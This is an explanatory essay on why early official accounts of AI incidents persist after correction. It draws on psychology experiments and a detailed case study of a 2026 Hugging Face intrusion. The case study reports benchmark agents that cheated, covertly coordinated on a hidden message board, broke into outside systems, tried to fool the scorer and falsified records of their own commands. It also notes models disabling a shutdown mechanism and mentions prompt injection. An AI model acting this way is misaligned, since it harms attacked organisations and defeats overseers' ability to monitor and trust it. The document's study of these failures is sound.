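# How premature official explanations of AI incidents persist after being corrected

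## What a first official account is and how it can go wrong

An AI incident is an event in which the development or use of an artificial intelligence system caused harm or came close to it. Examples include a driverless car hitting a pedestrian, a face-recognition match leading police to the wrong person, and a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice. The first official account is the earliest explanation of what went wrong from a body with authority or privileged access, such as the developer, a police force or a regulator. It may be sound, but it may also contain a premature explanation, which is a causal claim made before gathering the evidence needed to test it. A premature explanation can turn out to be true, but when it is false, some people keep reasoning from it even after it has been corrected.

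Organisations that track incidents disagree about whether to count near misses. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, reserves "incident" for actual harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment, and classifies near misses as "hazards". The AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported cases, includes near misses. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives the example of a robot that behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power; a robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down would usually not qualify. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) noted that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025, and adopted one that covers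 both harm and near misses. The broader definition suits the study of explanations because a company that avoids harm by luck still has to explain why harm nearly occurred.

### Four claims in one statement

An official statement about an AI failure often combines four claims: what happened, what caused it, what the system was trying to do, and who is to blame. Suppose a hospital uses an AI assistant to manage its appointments. One Monday, the hospital announces that the assistant cancelled 300 appointments over the weekend, that a faulty update from the software vendor caused the cancellations, that the assistant was trying to clear duplicate bookings, and that the vendor is at fault. Any one of these claims could be wrong even if the others are right.

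One part of Monday's account could turn out to be wrong while the rest holds. A recount might put the number at 340. Engineers might find that the update wasn't the cause and trace the cancellations to a setting that the vendor got wrong when it installed the assistant in the spring. The assistant would still have been clearing duplicates, and the vendor would still be at fault. The assistant's log might show that it was emptying slots to meet a waiting-time target rather than clearing duplicates, even though the vendor's update did set it off. Or a letter might show that the vendor told the hospital to test the update before installing it, which would move the blame to the hospital.

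Organisations sometimes report only the event because they know nothing more. Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, but it did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had done it, in a single statement that gave the event, a technical cause and a motive, and that it described as "preliminary findings".

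Incidents seldom have a single cause, so the claim about cause, which looks the most straightforward of the four, can be true but incomplete. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) treats an incident as the end of a chain of causes. In its example, an AI agent sends a user's private data to a stranger after a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page. The malicious page is one cause. The developer's failure to screen what the agent reads is another, and the agent's misreading of the situation may be a third. A company that named only the malicious page would be telling the truth but drawing attention away from its own part in the incident.

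Claims about what a system was trying to do are harder to establish, because the same behaviour fits many motives. An Alignment Forum post, *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, distinguishes a mistake, where the system caused harm without realising it, from misalignment, where the system knowingly violated the user's intent. The post uses "motive" to mean little more than a simple factor that helps explain a model's behaviour across many situations. Whether an incident was a mistake or misalignment affects which fix will work. If a model deletes oversight code out of confusion, a filter that blocks destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough, but a model that meant to escape oversight would find a way around the filter.

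The same post collects ten cases in which alarming behaviour turned out to have a milder explanation. In one of them, models working on mathematics problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, even after instructions to leave it alone. This looked like self-preservation, but Rajamanoharan and Nanda traced it to confusion over whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority, and the behaviour disappeared once the instructions made the priority clear. The ten cases were chosen to make a point, so they don't show how often a first alarm is wrong, and a reassuring first explanation can be just as premature.

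Assigning blame requires knowing how the harm happened, who had which duties, who had been warned, and who could have stopped it. The AI Incident Database lists a system as "implicated" when it played an important role in the chain of events. Atherton and McGregor warn their editors that the word does not establish sole responsibility, unlawful conduct by the developer, or a technical defect.

### Why the explanations come early

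Much of the difficulty comes from unequal access to evidence. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) sorts investigators by what they can access. The developer can examine a model's training data and its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A firm that deploys somebody else's model has the logs, the prompts and records of the system's tool use, but cannot look inside the model. An outside regulator typically sees the inputs and outputs, and needs the developer's cooperation for anything more.

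They work through an invented case in which a financial firm's assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually triggers an unauthorised transaction. The cause could be poisoned training data, a corrupted entry in the assistant's reference documents, a prompt injection, an update to the model or a weak check on transactions. The developer can test the training data directly, while the regulator has to experiment on a substitute model and gets a much less certain answer. Real investigators often have a mix of these kinds of access, but the party best able to explain a failure still often has a stake in the explanation. Atherton and McGregor observe that a company's own document can be authoritative about what the company did and still be self-protective about responsibility.

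Some of the evidence also disappears quickly. The text a model was processing when it acted and its internal state exist only briefly, and operators rarely save them. A provider may update the model without telling anyone, after which outsiders can no longer reproduce the behaviour. Public databases do little to fill the gap because they rely on voluntary reports, which Ezell and colleagues say usually leave out sensitive material such as the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works.

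Where the logs do survive, there may be too many for people to read. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from advanced AI, spent six days at OpenAI examining the Hugging Face intrusion. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). They had to rely on AI agents for most of the reading, and sometimes didn't notice the agents' errors for quite a while.

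Even with full access to a system, investigators may not be able to determine what caused an incident. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. Although the company could consult its own training records, it still hedged its explanation, saying that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, "may have played a part" in combination. Ezell and colleagues use the episode to show that a cause can be unclear even to the developer.

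The public asks for explanations before investigations are finished. Two days after OpenAI's first statement about Hugging Face, journalists were questioning its president, Greg Brockman, who told them that the company was still investigating. The next day, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) quoted several questions, including how the model had rationalised its behaviour. That question is about motive, and claims about motive take the longest to check. Any answer given before a full investigation is finished rests on partial evidence, and METR acknowledges that investigating such an incident fully could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

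METR has suggested narrower initial inquiries that would give the public basic facts sooner. This comes close to staged reporting, in which an organisation publishes dated initial, interim and final reports, each stating what it knows, what it has assessed and what it does not know. METR also wants independent investigations, run by people who do not answer to the organisation whose system failed. Such independence does not guarantee access. OpenAI set the range of dates that Wijk and colleagues examined, and it could remove non-public information from their report.

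### False, incomplete and unsupported accounts

If the vendor's update turns out to have been harmless, the hospital's Monday account was false. The account was incomplete if the update did start the cancellations but they went through only because the hospital had switched off a confirmation step. In that case, a reader would have learned the wrong lesson about how to prevent a repeat, even though the account was right about the update.

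A premature explanation can turn out to be true. If nobody had opened the logs by Monday and the hospital's spokesman blamed the update because it was recent, his explanation was premature even if the logs later confirmed it. Whether an explanation is premature depends on the evidence someone has when they offer it. Investigators can also check their records carefully and still be wrong because the records are misleading. In roughly 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues reviewed, agents had tampered with the record of their own commands. The instances they found were small experiments and easy to spot, but the researchers could not rule out subtler ones.

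Anyone who judges first accounts only by whether they turned out to be correct will reward some guessers and punish some careful investigators. Psychologists call this error outcome bias, which means judging the quality of a decision by how it turned out rather than by what the person knew when making it.

A correction is any later statement that changes an earlier one. A retraction withdraws a claim without replacing it, as when the hospital says that the update did not cause the cancellations. A replacement gives a different cause, such as a wrong setting. A supplement keeps the original claim and adds something it left out, such as the fact that the confirmation step was off. OpenAI's updates of 28 and 29 July 2026 were mostly supplements; one added that the models had also used accounts on four other services.

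*The Psychological Drivers of Misinformation Belief and its Resistance to Correction* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2022) draws a slightly different distinction, between a retraction, which only denies the claim, and a refutation, which explains why the claim was false. A refutation need not name the true cause. The hospital could show that the cancellations began an hour before the update arrived without knowing what caused them.

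### What counts as persistence

An explanation persists when people still infer from it, repeat it or act on it after a correction is available. Showing this requires the dates of both the correction and the later use. Suppose the hospital publishes its correction about the update in March. If a journalist writes in June that a faulty update cancelled the appointments, or the hospital board withholds the vendor's fee in June because it still blames the update, the explanation has persisted. The original press release may still be online in June, but that doesn't show what anyone believes. A newspaper article from the day after the announcement isn't evidence of persistence either, because no correction had been published yet.

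The correction also has to concern the same claim. If the hospital revised only the number of appointments, a writer who still blames the vendor is not repeating a claim that the hospital withdrew. Some people will read the correction and find it weak, perhaps because it came from a party with something to gain. They also help the old explanation persist, but showing that they are wrong to keep using it requires a further argument.

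Many others will still believe the first account simply because they never saw the correction. The continued influence effect is the tendency to keep using a claim in reasoning after learning that it has been withdrawn. Ecker and colleagues stress that people often do this even while accepting the correction as true. According to Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026), in *The continued influence effect and situation models*, the effect tends to be stronger when the original source was more credible, which would make a mistaken official explanation more persistent than a rumour.

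People who know how something turned out typically feel that the outcome was always likely, which is called hindsight bias (Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler, 2022, *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*). A reader who knows about the wrong setting may therefore struggle to believe that anyone honestly suspected the update. Psychologists measure three components of the bias: misremembering what one had expected, seeing the outcome as inevitable, and seeing it as foreseeable. *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* treats these separately.

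Few if any experiments have tested either tendency on an official explanation of an AI incident, so applying them to such explanations is an inference from other material. Documented cases can make that inference more or less plausible, but they cannot replace experiments.

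## The 2026 Hugging Face intrusion: how the explanation changed

OpenAI first explained the break-in at Hugging Face on 21 July 2026, then added to or changed that explanation on 28 July, 29 July, 5 August and 26 August. Each version has a public date, so anyone can check what a reader could have known at any point and which early claims OpenAI later revised.

The models were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark (standardised test) of hacking ability with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent, meaning a model with tools that let it act on its own, receives a piece of software with a known flaw. The agent must use the flaw to retrieve a hidden string of text, called the flag, and submit it as proof of success. OpenAI ran the test with some safeguards off to measure the most the models could do.

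### The statement of 21 July

OpenAI had about a day between learning of its role and explaining it in public. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, the company had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach affected its data. On 19 July a monitoring tool raised an alarm about activity on OpenAI's own systems, and the next day staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) used a video of an OpenAI talk to reconstruct what happened next. When staff asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, they learned that it had already done so because an attacker had used them, and so discovered that the attacker was OpenAI's own models.

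The following day, OpenAI called its findings preliminary but expressed no doubt about the motive. It wrote that "all evidence" suggested the models were "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym. It also wrote that the models had taken test solutions directly from Hugging Face's production database, the live database behind the company's service.

The claim about motive was a premature explanation because nobody could have examined most of the evidence when it was made. Two weeks later, OpenAI was still investigating and was using AI to work through more than 7 billion logs, according to SC Media's *OpenAI reveals agents planned ‘collective attacks’ via secret ‘message board’* (2026).

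OpenAI did not say how many agents were involved or when the incident began, and did not mention that agents had communicated with one another. Its statement refers to "the models" in some passages and "the model" in others, so a reader could picture one system or several. Headline writers tended to refer to a single model, as in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) and *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026), from the German broadcaster DW, although the first sentence of the DW report uses "models".

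The press repeated the motive largely unchanged. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, published the following week, describes models that hacked Hugging Face "to steal the answers" to a benchmark. Nobody had contradicted that explanation yet, so its repetition in July is not evidence that it persisted after being corrected.

### Two updates and a conference talk

On 24 July OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date for it, Fortune reported. OpenAI first updated its statement on 28 July, explaining that the "pre-release model" mentioned there was a research prototype it had never planned to release. It also said that, of the four accounts the models had used on other services, one had served as a relay and another as storage, and the models had only read from the other two. On 29 July it added that it was working with outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike,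 and that METR and Redwood Research would assess the models' behaviour. Hugging Face's 23-page report came out at the same time, according to Fortune (2026). Neither of OpenAI's updates addressed the motive.

More facts came out on 5 August, when two OpenAI employees, the alignment researcher Eric Wallace and the security engineer Michael Dalton, spoke at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*, notes that companies typically put such details in a blog post or written report. OpenAI chose the talk after the organisers invited it to speak.

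Wallace and Dalton's account starts earlier, in May. Agents stuck on their tasks began leaving notes for one another in a service that supplied them with software packages, and the notes became a message board. By 26 May, agents had found a way to reach the internet through the same service. In early July, they overloaded it and caused an outage. OpenAI then repaired the flaw they had been using and deleted the messages. The agents built a new board within days, and the attack on Hugging Face developed from it.

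Many people learned of the talk from reporters, whose versions differed in small ways. Forlini wrote that researchers had given the models tasks that "should have been impossible", which sounds like a design choice. SC Media reported Wallace's explanation that the team had made some tasks impossible by accident, in one case by forgetting to upload a file. Axios reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) that the model that first reached the internet in May was also one of those that attacked Hugging Face. In Willison's timeline, OpenAI's training of the "highly persistent" model behind most of the attack began on 11 June, when the model could already benefit from messages that earlier models had left.

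On 28 July OpenAI had reported finding no other activity as severe as the attack on Hugging Face. In the talk, however, Wallace and Dalton described agents taking administrator control of part of OpenAI's own research systems, so OpenAI may have meant only attacks on outside companies.

The stated motive stayed the same. According to Axios, the speakers described agents going after outside systems that they "believed might contain answers to their evaluation tasks". This repeated the original explanation in a much more detailed account from two people who had worked on the investigation, so listeners had good reason to think it had been confirmed.

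### The reports of 26 August

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, and METR and Redwood published theirs the same day. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives the length of OpenAI's report as 37 pages and that of METR and Redwood's as 91.

Until then the public had little idea how many agents had taken part. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a mid-August guide by the blogger Dubach, measured the attack in actions. Hugging Face had recovered about 17,600 of them, spread over four and a half days, and a few agents running continuously could have produced that many. Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files,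 and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of the research prototype, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released to the public.

The agents had also organised themselves far more than the word "notes" suggests. One took over the work of another whose budget was running out, and sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Some agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own chances on the test, so that others could learn from the results. Once the attack on Hugging Face sped up on 11 July, more than 90% of the agents already established on the board joined in.

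Wijk and colleagues gave a different main motive for the attack, based on the agents' chains of thought. Many of these concerned the scorer, the program that marks the test. Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete in the intended way. ExploitGym's creators estimate that this is true of 30 to 40% of the target programs, and OpenAI found 198 of the 898 tasks that none of its models had ever solved. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task.

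They could have handed in their flags at that point and passed. But they had read the benchmark's published paper and concluded that the scorer would also read the record of their work and fail them if they had obtained the flags by another route. They then spent most of their joint effort looking for a way to fool this check. They attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped records of other ExploitGym runs would show how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check.

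The evidence for this motive is good but not overwhelming. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or the records of other runs. Asked to pick one main reason for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check the labels carefully, and an agent that wanted another run's record may have hoped it contained an answer, clues about the scoring, or both. Many agents had no clear plan and hoped to find something useful. The first agent to run its own commands on Hugging Face's servers wrote about looking for hidden records of its exact task, which fits OpenAI's original explanation fairly well.

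The investigators' understanding changed a good deal during August. During their first two visits to OpenAI, they thought a name that kept appearing on the board referred to a phase of a project. On the third visit, they realised that it usually referred to one agent, which was coordinating hundreds of others.

The incident's start date depends on which events one counts. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent accidentally left a file in the package service on 8 May, and another wrote the first note on 12 May. The report dates the start of the relevant events to 8 July and the compromise of Hugging Face to 11–13 July. Agents doing unrelated work had also used other people's Hugging Face accounts in May, but OpenAI found no evidence connecting this to the attack.

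| Account | Scale | Coordination | Motive | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 21 July | A combination of models, no count of agents | No mention | Obtaining test solutions | No date |
| OpenAI, 28–29 July | Same models, plus four accounts on other services | No mention | No change | No date |
| OpenAI's talk, 5 August, as Axios reported it | Many agents, no total | A shared message board | Finding answers | May |
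| OpenAI, 26 August | Two models, mainly the research prototype | A "collective" that shared tools and findings | Mainly finding solutions online | First note 12 May, relevant events from 8 July |
| Wijk and colleagues, 26 August | About 1,200 agents on the board, about 700 in the attack | Assignments, handovers and joint experiments | Mainly learning how the scorer worked | Main board 8 July; events in May outside their remit |

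### Retraction, replacement or supplement

Most of what OpenAI published after 21 July added to its earlier account, including details of the message board, the events of May and the outage, but some additions changed how a reader would understand that account. In July, directly after describing the attack on Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The wording is still defensible, but many readers must have concluded that OpenAI itself had detected the attack. Its August report makes clear that the alarm came on 19 July, six days after the attack ended, and concerned agents' activity on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI says that this activity played no part in the events that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

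OpenAI's explanation of the cause also expanded. In July it pointed to reduced safeguards, a previously unknown software flaw and the models' skill, though it also acknowledged that its monitoring of internal tests needed to improve. In August it added two more causes, the impossible tasks and training runs that had rewarded cheating. It also disclosed in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had tools for monitoring models' reasoning but had not run them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. These additions do not contradict the July account, but they place much more of the responsibility on the company.

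Two changes come closer to replacing the earlier explanation. OpenAI first described a model as "pre-release", which suggests that customers will soon be using it, but on 28 July called it a research prototype that it had never planned to release. The order of events also changed. According to the July statement, the models moved through OpenAI's research systems to a machine with internet access, and then turned to Hugging Face. According to the August report, they reached the internet through the package service, and got furthest into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. OpenAI presented this as a fresh chronology, so a reader would have to compare the two texts to notice the difference.

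None of these changes was a retraction, and OpenAI did not retract its explanation of the motive either. In its technical report, OpenAI wrote that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online", and cited the attack on Hugging Face as an example of models trying to find or steal the answer to a task. It noted separately that the agents had sometimes tried to hide from the scorer how they obtained the flag.

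The blog post that OpenAI published alongside the report contains both explanations. In one passage, OpenAI calls looking up solutions online "a primary driver" of the incident. In another, it explains that most agents already had the right flag, and that concern about the scorer often kept them working on Hugging Face days after they had found it. On 25 August, the page with the July statement still included the original sentences about motive, below the updates.

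OpenAI knew of the competing explanation when it published, because Wijk and colleagues had sent it a nearly final draft on 19 August and received its comments the next night. The first explanation may have influenced how OpenAI's staff interpreted the later evidence, but the staff may also have been answering a broader question. Wijk and colleagues concentrated on one week in July, while OpenAI reviewed months of training in which models had often cheated by looking up answers.

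Answer-seeking is arguably still part of the explanation. If about 30% of the agents were mainly after solutions or records of other runs, the old explanation was incomplete rather than false. The agents also took test material from Hugging Face. OpenAI's report describes them downloading private files from CyberGym, a benchmark that shares many tasks with ExploitGym. However, the August findings undermine the July claim that all the evidence pointed to one motive.

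### What an informed reader had believed

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, started work on the case on 29 July, a week before the Black Hat talk. After the reports came out, she listed five things she had got badly wrong at the start. She had thought the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal the answer keys. She had assumed that only a few agents were involved, perhaps because several had escaped separately or one had created the others. She had seen reports that agents were leaving notes, but suspected that journalists had misunderstood the summaries models write for themselves during long tasks, or that agents had occasionally come across one another's files. She was also surprised by how readily agents sacrificed their own chances for the group, and by how hard they worked to falsify the record of their actions.

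Only her mistake about answer keys repeats something OpenAI had said. Her mistakes about scale and messaging were guesses about what she hadn't been told. She knew that more than one model was involved but not how many agents there were or how they were connected, so she imagined familiar arrangements. OpenAI's July statement gave her no information about sacrifice or falsified records, and she had not previously seen agents make sophisticated efforts to cover up their misbehaviour. A reader who believed every word of the July statement could therefore have seriously misunderstood the incident, even though only part of the misunderstanding came from OpenAI.

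Cotra is a specialist who had read press coverage as well as OpenAI's statement, and she described her earlier beliefs after she knew what had happened. Hindsight bias would tend to make her understate her errors, so her list is fairly believable. But it is one person's recollection and doesn't show how common these beliefs were. It also isn't a case of persistence, because she gave up the old explanation after seeing the evidence.

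### Coverage after the correction

Three news articles about the reports of 26 August show little sign that the old explanation of the agents' motive persisted. Forlini, writing the same day, accepted the new explanation without qualification. She quotes METR and Redwood's explanation that the agents' main reason was "to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it", and reports their observation that media accounts had commonly described the attack as an attempt to cheat on the benchmark.

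iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating*, an undated article about the same reports, sets the new motive against the July statement and calls it the "latest story change". Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*, from 29 August, adopts the new figures and describes the agents' efforts to make their cheating look legitimate. It does not explain why they attacked Hugging Face in particular, so a reader who had learned the old motive in July would find nothing there to correct it.

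Some of this coverage made the new motive sound more uniform than the evidence supports. Forlini calls the attack "an elaborate cover up", and iTnews says the agents broke in to hide that they had already cheated. Neither mentions that about three in ten of the agents in the sample seemed to be mainly after solutions or other agents' records. Either article could leave a reader as sure of a single motive as OpenAI had sounded in July.

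Three articles are too few to estimate a rate, and they are unlikely to contain the old explanation because they are about the new findings. It is more likely to survive in something written months later that mentions the break-in only as background. Even then, persistence would be hard to establish, because a writer who says that the models were trying to get the answers can cite OpenAI's August report and would be repeating a claim that the company had not withdrawn.

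## Why a withdrawn explanation keeps influencing reasoning

Someone who repeats the old motive for the Hugging Face attack may never have seen the August reports, or may be citing a company that still stands by that motive. Psychologists can rule out both possibilities in the laboratory. They give people a short news story, withdraw one claim, check who noticed the withdrawal, and then ask questions that the withdrawn claim would help answer. The stories are about invented fires, crashes and pollution rather than AI failures.

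### The warehouse fire

The psychologists Wilkes and Leatherbarrow devised the standard experiment in 1988. Johnson and Seifert adapted it in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* (1993) to study why people keep relying on a withdrawn claim. They gave 61 students at the University of Michigan a booklet of 13 short messages about a fire at a stationery warehouse. In the fourth message, a fire captain suspects a short circuit in the wiring of a closet. In the fifth, a police investigator passes on reports that the closet had contained cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders. The next few messages describe oily smoke, intense heat, explosions and toxic fumes, all of which paint and gas would explain. In the eleventh, the same investigator says that the closet had been empty.

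The students then wrote down what they remembered, spent ten minutes on an unrelated task and filled in a questionnaire. Ten questions asked about facts in the messages, ten asked for inferences, such as what could have caused the explosions, and the last two asked whether the students had noticed any corrections. A coder who did not know which version a student had read counted the answers that fitted the paint-and-gas story, including those that blamed carelessness or mentioned the closet without saying it was empty.

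Some people would guess at paint or carelessness anyway, so the experiment included two comparison groups. One group read the story without the correction, to show how much the claim influences people when nobody withdraws it. The other read from the start that the closet was empty, but learned that a shop across the street sold paint and gas cylinders. On average, students who read no correction gave 3.88 answers that fitted the paint-and-gas story, those who read about the shop gave 1.13, and those who read the claim and its correction gave 3.40. The correction made no statistically detectable difference, although 80% of the students who received it remembered it.

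This scoring is generous. *The Implications of Corrections* (Bush, Johnson and Seifert, 1994), which used the same story, counts "They thought oil and paint cans" towards the total. A student who wrote that may have understood that the police had changed their minds. When Johnson and Seifert asked directly what was responsible for the fire, only 13% of the students named the paint and gas. This shows that a claim can affect people's answers about smoke and explosions even when few of them would name it as the cause of the fire. The 13% figure does not show that the correction worked, because it includes students whose version never withdrew the claim.

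The effect appeared again in a close replication, but it was smaller. Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It’s false*, translated the story into French and tested 44 people online. For each of six questions, participants divided ten points among four possible answers, one of which fitted the withdrawn claim. People who had read the claim and its correction gave those answers 21.7 of the 60 points, compared with 15.8 from people who had never read the claim. An even split would have given them 15.

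### When the correction names another cause

A retraction leaves the fire unexplained. In a second experiment, with 81 students, Johnson and Seifert tested whether supplying a different cause helps. After the correction, some students read that firefighters had found petrol-soaked rags and several emptied steel drums. The message didn't mention arson, but the students could easily infer it.

| What the students read | Answers fitting paint and gas | Answers fitting arson | Direct mentions of paint and gas |
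|---|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas, never withdrawn | 4.32 | 1.47 | 3.47 |
| Paint and gas, withdrawn | 4.14 | 1.33 | 3.71 |
| Paint and gas, withdrawn, then signs of arson | 2.60 | 4.00 | 3.25 |
| Signs of arson only | 2.10 | 4.33 | 0.29 |

The plain retraction again had almost no effect. When signs of arson were added, the number of answers that fit paint and gas fell most of the way to the level of students who had never heard of them. The students also suspected arson about as often as that group did. They still mentioned paint and gas directly almost as often as before, but some of those mentions came from summaries written from memory, where they may have been retelling the story.

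A replacement explanation has to account for what the withdrawn one explained. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* relays the advice that an alternative explanation should match the original in relevance and complexity. That may be difficult after an AI incident, because "the update did it" is easy to grasp, whereas the true cause might be a setting, a missing confirmation step and a misread instruction that did harm only in combination.

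Because of this finding, an organisation that has just withdrawn one explanation may also be tempted to offer another at once, since that could make the correction more effective. But if nobody has yet tested the new explanation, it is as premature as the old one. The rags and drums in the experiment worked because they were plausible, whether or not they were the true cause.

### Why the old cause survives

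Psychologists have several explanations for the effect, and more than one may be right. The most prominent is that people understand an event by building a mental model of what caused what. If the closet was empty, nothing in the model explains the oily smoke or the explosions, and readers may prefer a complete but wrong model to a correct one with a gap. The answers of students who read about the shop across the street support this idea. Most could say what the shop sold, but they rarely used it to explain the fire, because paint in another building had no place in the chain of causes. The idea also fits the finding that a correction works better when it names another cause.

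Readers may also draw conclusions from a claim before the correction arrives, then fail to find and revise them all. In the invented hospital case, someone who hears on Monday that the vendor's update cancelled 300 appointments may decide that the vendor tests its software badly, and may keep that opinion after the hospital says the update was not the cause. Johnson and Seifert (1992), in *Memory and Discredited Information*, tested this by varying where the correction appeared in a story. Some of the 64 students read the correction immediately after the claim, before any mention of smoke or explosions, and others read it near the end.

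Students who read the immediate correction gave an average of 4.0 answers fitting the withdrawn claim, compared with 3.5 for students who read the delayed correction and 1.3 for students who never read the claim. The two corrected groups did not differ reliably, but the immediate correction should have worked much better if leftover conclusions were the whole problem. Readers seem to go back to a withdrawn claim when they need a cause, even if they learned that it was false before they had any use for it.

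A third explanation is that the failure happens when people answer questions. Their memory contains both the claim and the correction, but the claim comes to mind automatically, while remembering that it was false takes effort. Hey and colleagues cite earlier findings that the effect is stronger when the original claim is more familiar and when people recollect the retraction less well. But over 90% of the corrected students in the 1992 experiment remembered the correction, and excluding the rest did not change the pattern. This isn't decisive, because people remember a correction more easily when asked about corrections than when asked about toxic fumes.

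In a doctoral thesis, *(Dis)continuing the continued influence effect of misinformation*, Connor Desai (2018) found that people refer to a false claim even if they first encounter it in the correction. According to Laurent and colleagues' description of these experiments, readers who learned about the paint only from the correction mentioned it as often as readers who had first been told it as fact. The correction may have worked perfectly, bringing the misled readers down to the level of people who were never misled. Or hearing about a closet "reportedly containing" paint may be enough to make people think of paint when they explain a fire. In either case, comparing corrected readers with people who have never heard of the paint may exaggerate the original statement's effect.

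A motivational account, which Hey and colleagues credit to Susmann and Wegener, is that people avoid giving up an explanation because doing so is uncomfortable. This is hard to separate from the idea of a gap in the mental model, at least with the warehouse story, because signs of arson fill the gap and would also relieve the discomfort.

Hey and colleagues ran what they believe is the first direct test of the mental-model explanation. They gave 435 people in Britain a report about a waterworks that had stopped taking water from a river full of dead fish. In the report, one reporter blamed a pharmaceutical company for dumping chemicals, and a different reporter later said there was no evidence against the company. Each reporter was either a journalist with a record of accuracy or a blogger with a record of misleading people. After the accusation and again after the retraction, participants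 answered nine questions about how they understood the situation. Half learned about each reporter's record before reading that reporter's statement, and the others learned about it only after reading the statement and answering the questions. About 45 minutes later, everyone rated their agreement with statements that blamed the company.

Participants who knew the sources' records in advance blamed the company more when the accuser was credible and less when the person correcting the accusation was credible. Credibility made no difference among those who learned the records afterwards. They had this information well before the final test, so it should have helped them if the problem lay only in what people retrieve when they answer. The result suggests that people use a source's credibility while working out what happened, and seldom revise their understanding when they learn more about the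 source.

The experiment also linked participants' final ratings to the understanding they had formed just after the retraction. Statistically, that understanding accounted for all of the influence of the accuser's credibility and part of the influence of the corrector's. The nine questions used to measure it covered matters such as the health risk from the water, and participants could answer them without saying whether they believed the accusation. But this evidence is less conclusive because the researchers measured participants' understanding without varying it. Something else, such as a general suspicion of drug companies, could have influenced both their understanding and their final ratings. The timing result does not have this weakness, because the researchers decided at random who learned the records in advance.

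### When keeping some belief is reasonable

Most of this research treats any lingering influence as a mistake. Connor Desai, Pilditch and Madsen (2020) argue in *The rational continued influence of misinformation* that it can result from sound reasoning. A person who hears a claim and then a retraction has two conflicting statements and has to decide how much to trust each.

Suppose that before Monday's announcement, a patient thinks there is a 20% chance that the vendor's update cancelled the hospital's appointments. She expects the hospital to name the update with probability 0.8 if it was the cause, and with probability 0.1 if it was not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives her new level of belief after the hospital names it:

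(0.20 × 0.8) / (0.20 × 0.8 + 0.80 × 0.1) = 0.16 / 0.24 ≈ 0.67

The hospital then retracts the claim. She thinks that a retraction had a 0.9 probability if the update was harmless. But she also allows a 0.3 probability that the hospital would retract a true claim, perhaps because the vendor's lawyers had complained. Applying the rule again gives:

(0.67 × 0.3) / (0.67 × 0.3 + 0.33 × 0.9) ≈ 0.40

She now thinks the update is twice as likely to be at fault as she did at the start, and she has made no error. The hospital's first statement was eight times as likely if the update was at fault than if it was not. The retraction was only three times as likely if the update was harmless than if it was at fault, so it cancelled only part of the first statement's effect.

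The result changes if the retraction shows that the first statement had no basis. Suppose the hospital admits that its spokesman blamed the update before anyone had opened the logs, only because it was recent. He would have said the same thing whether or not the update was at fault, so his statement was never evidence, and her belief should return to 0.20. If the logs also contain evidence against the update, her belief should fall below 0.20. If the hospital says only that the update did not cause the cancellations, she has to guess how good the original evidence was.

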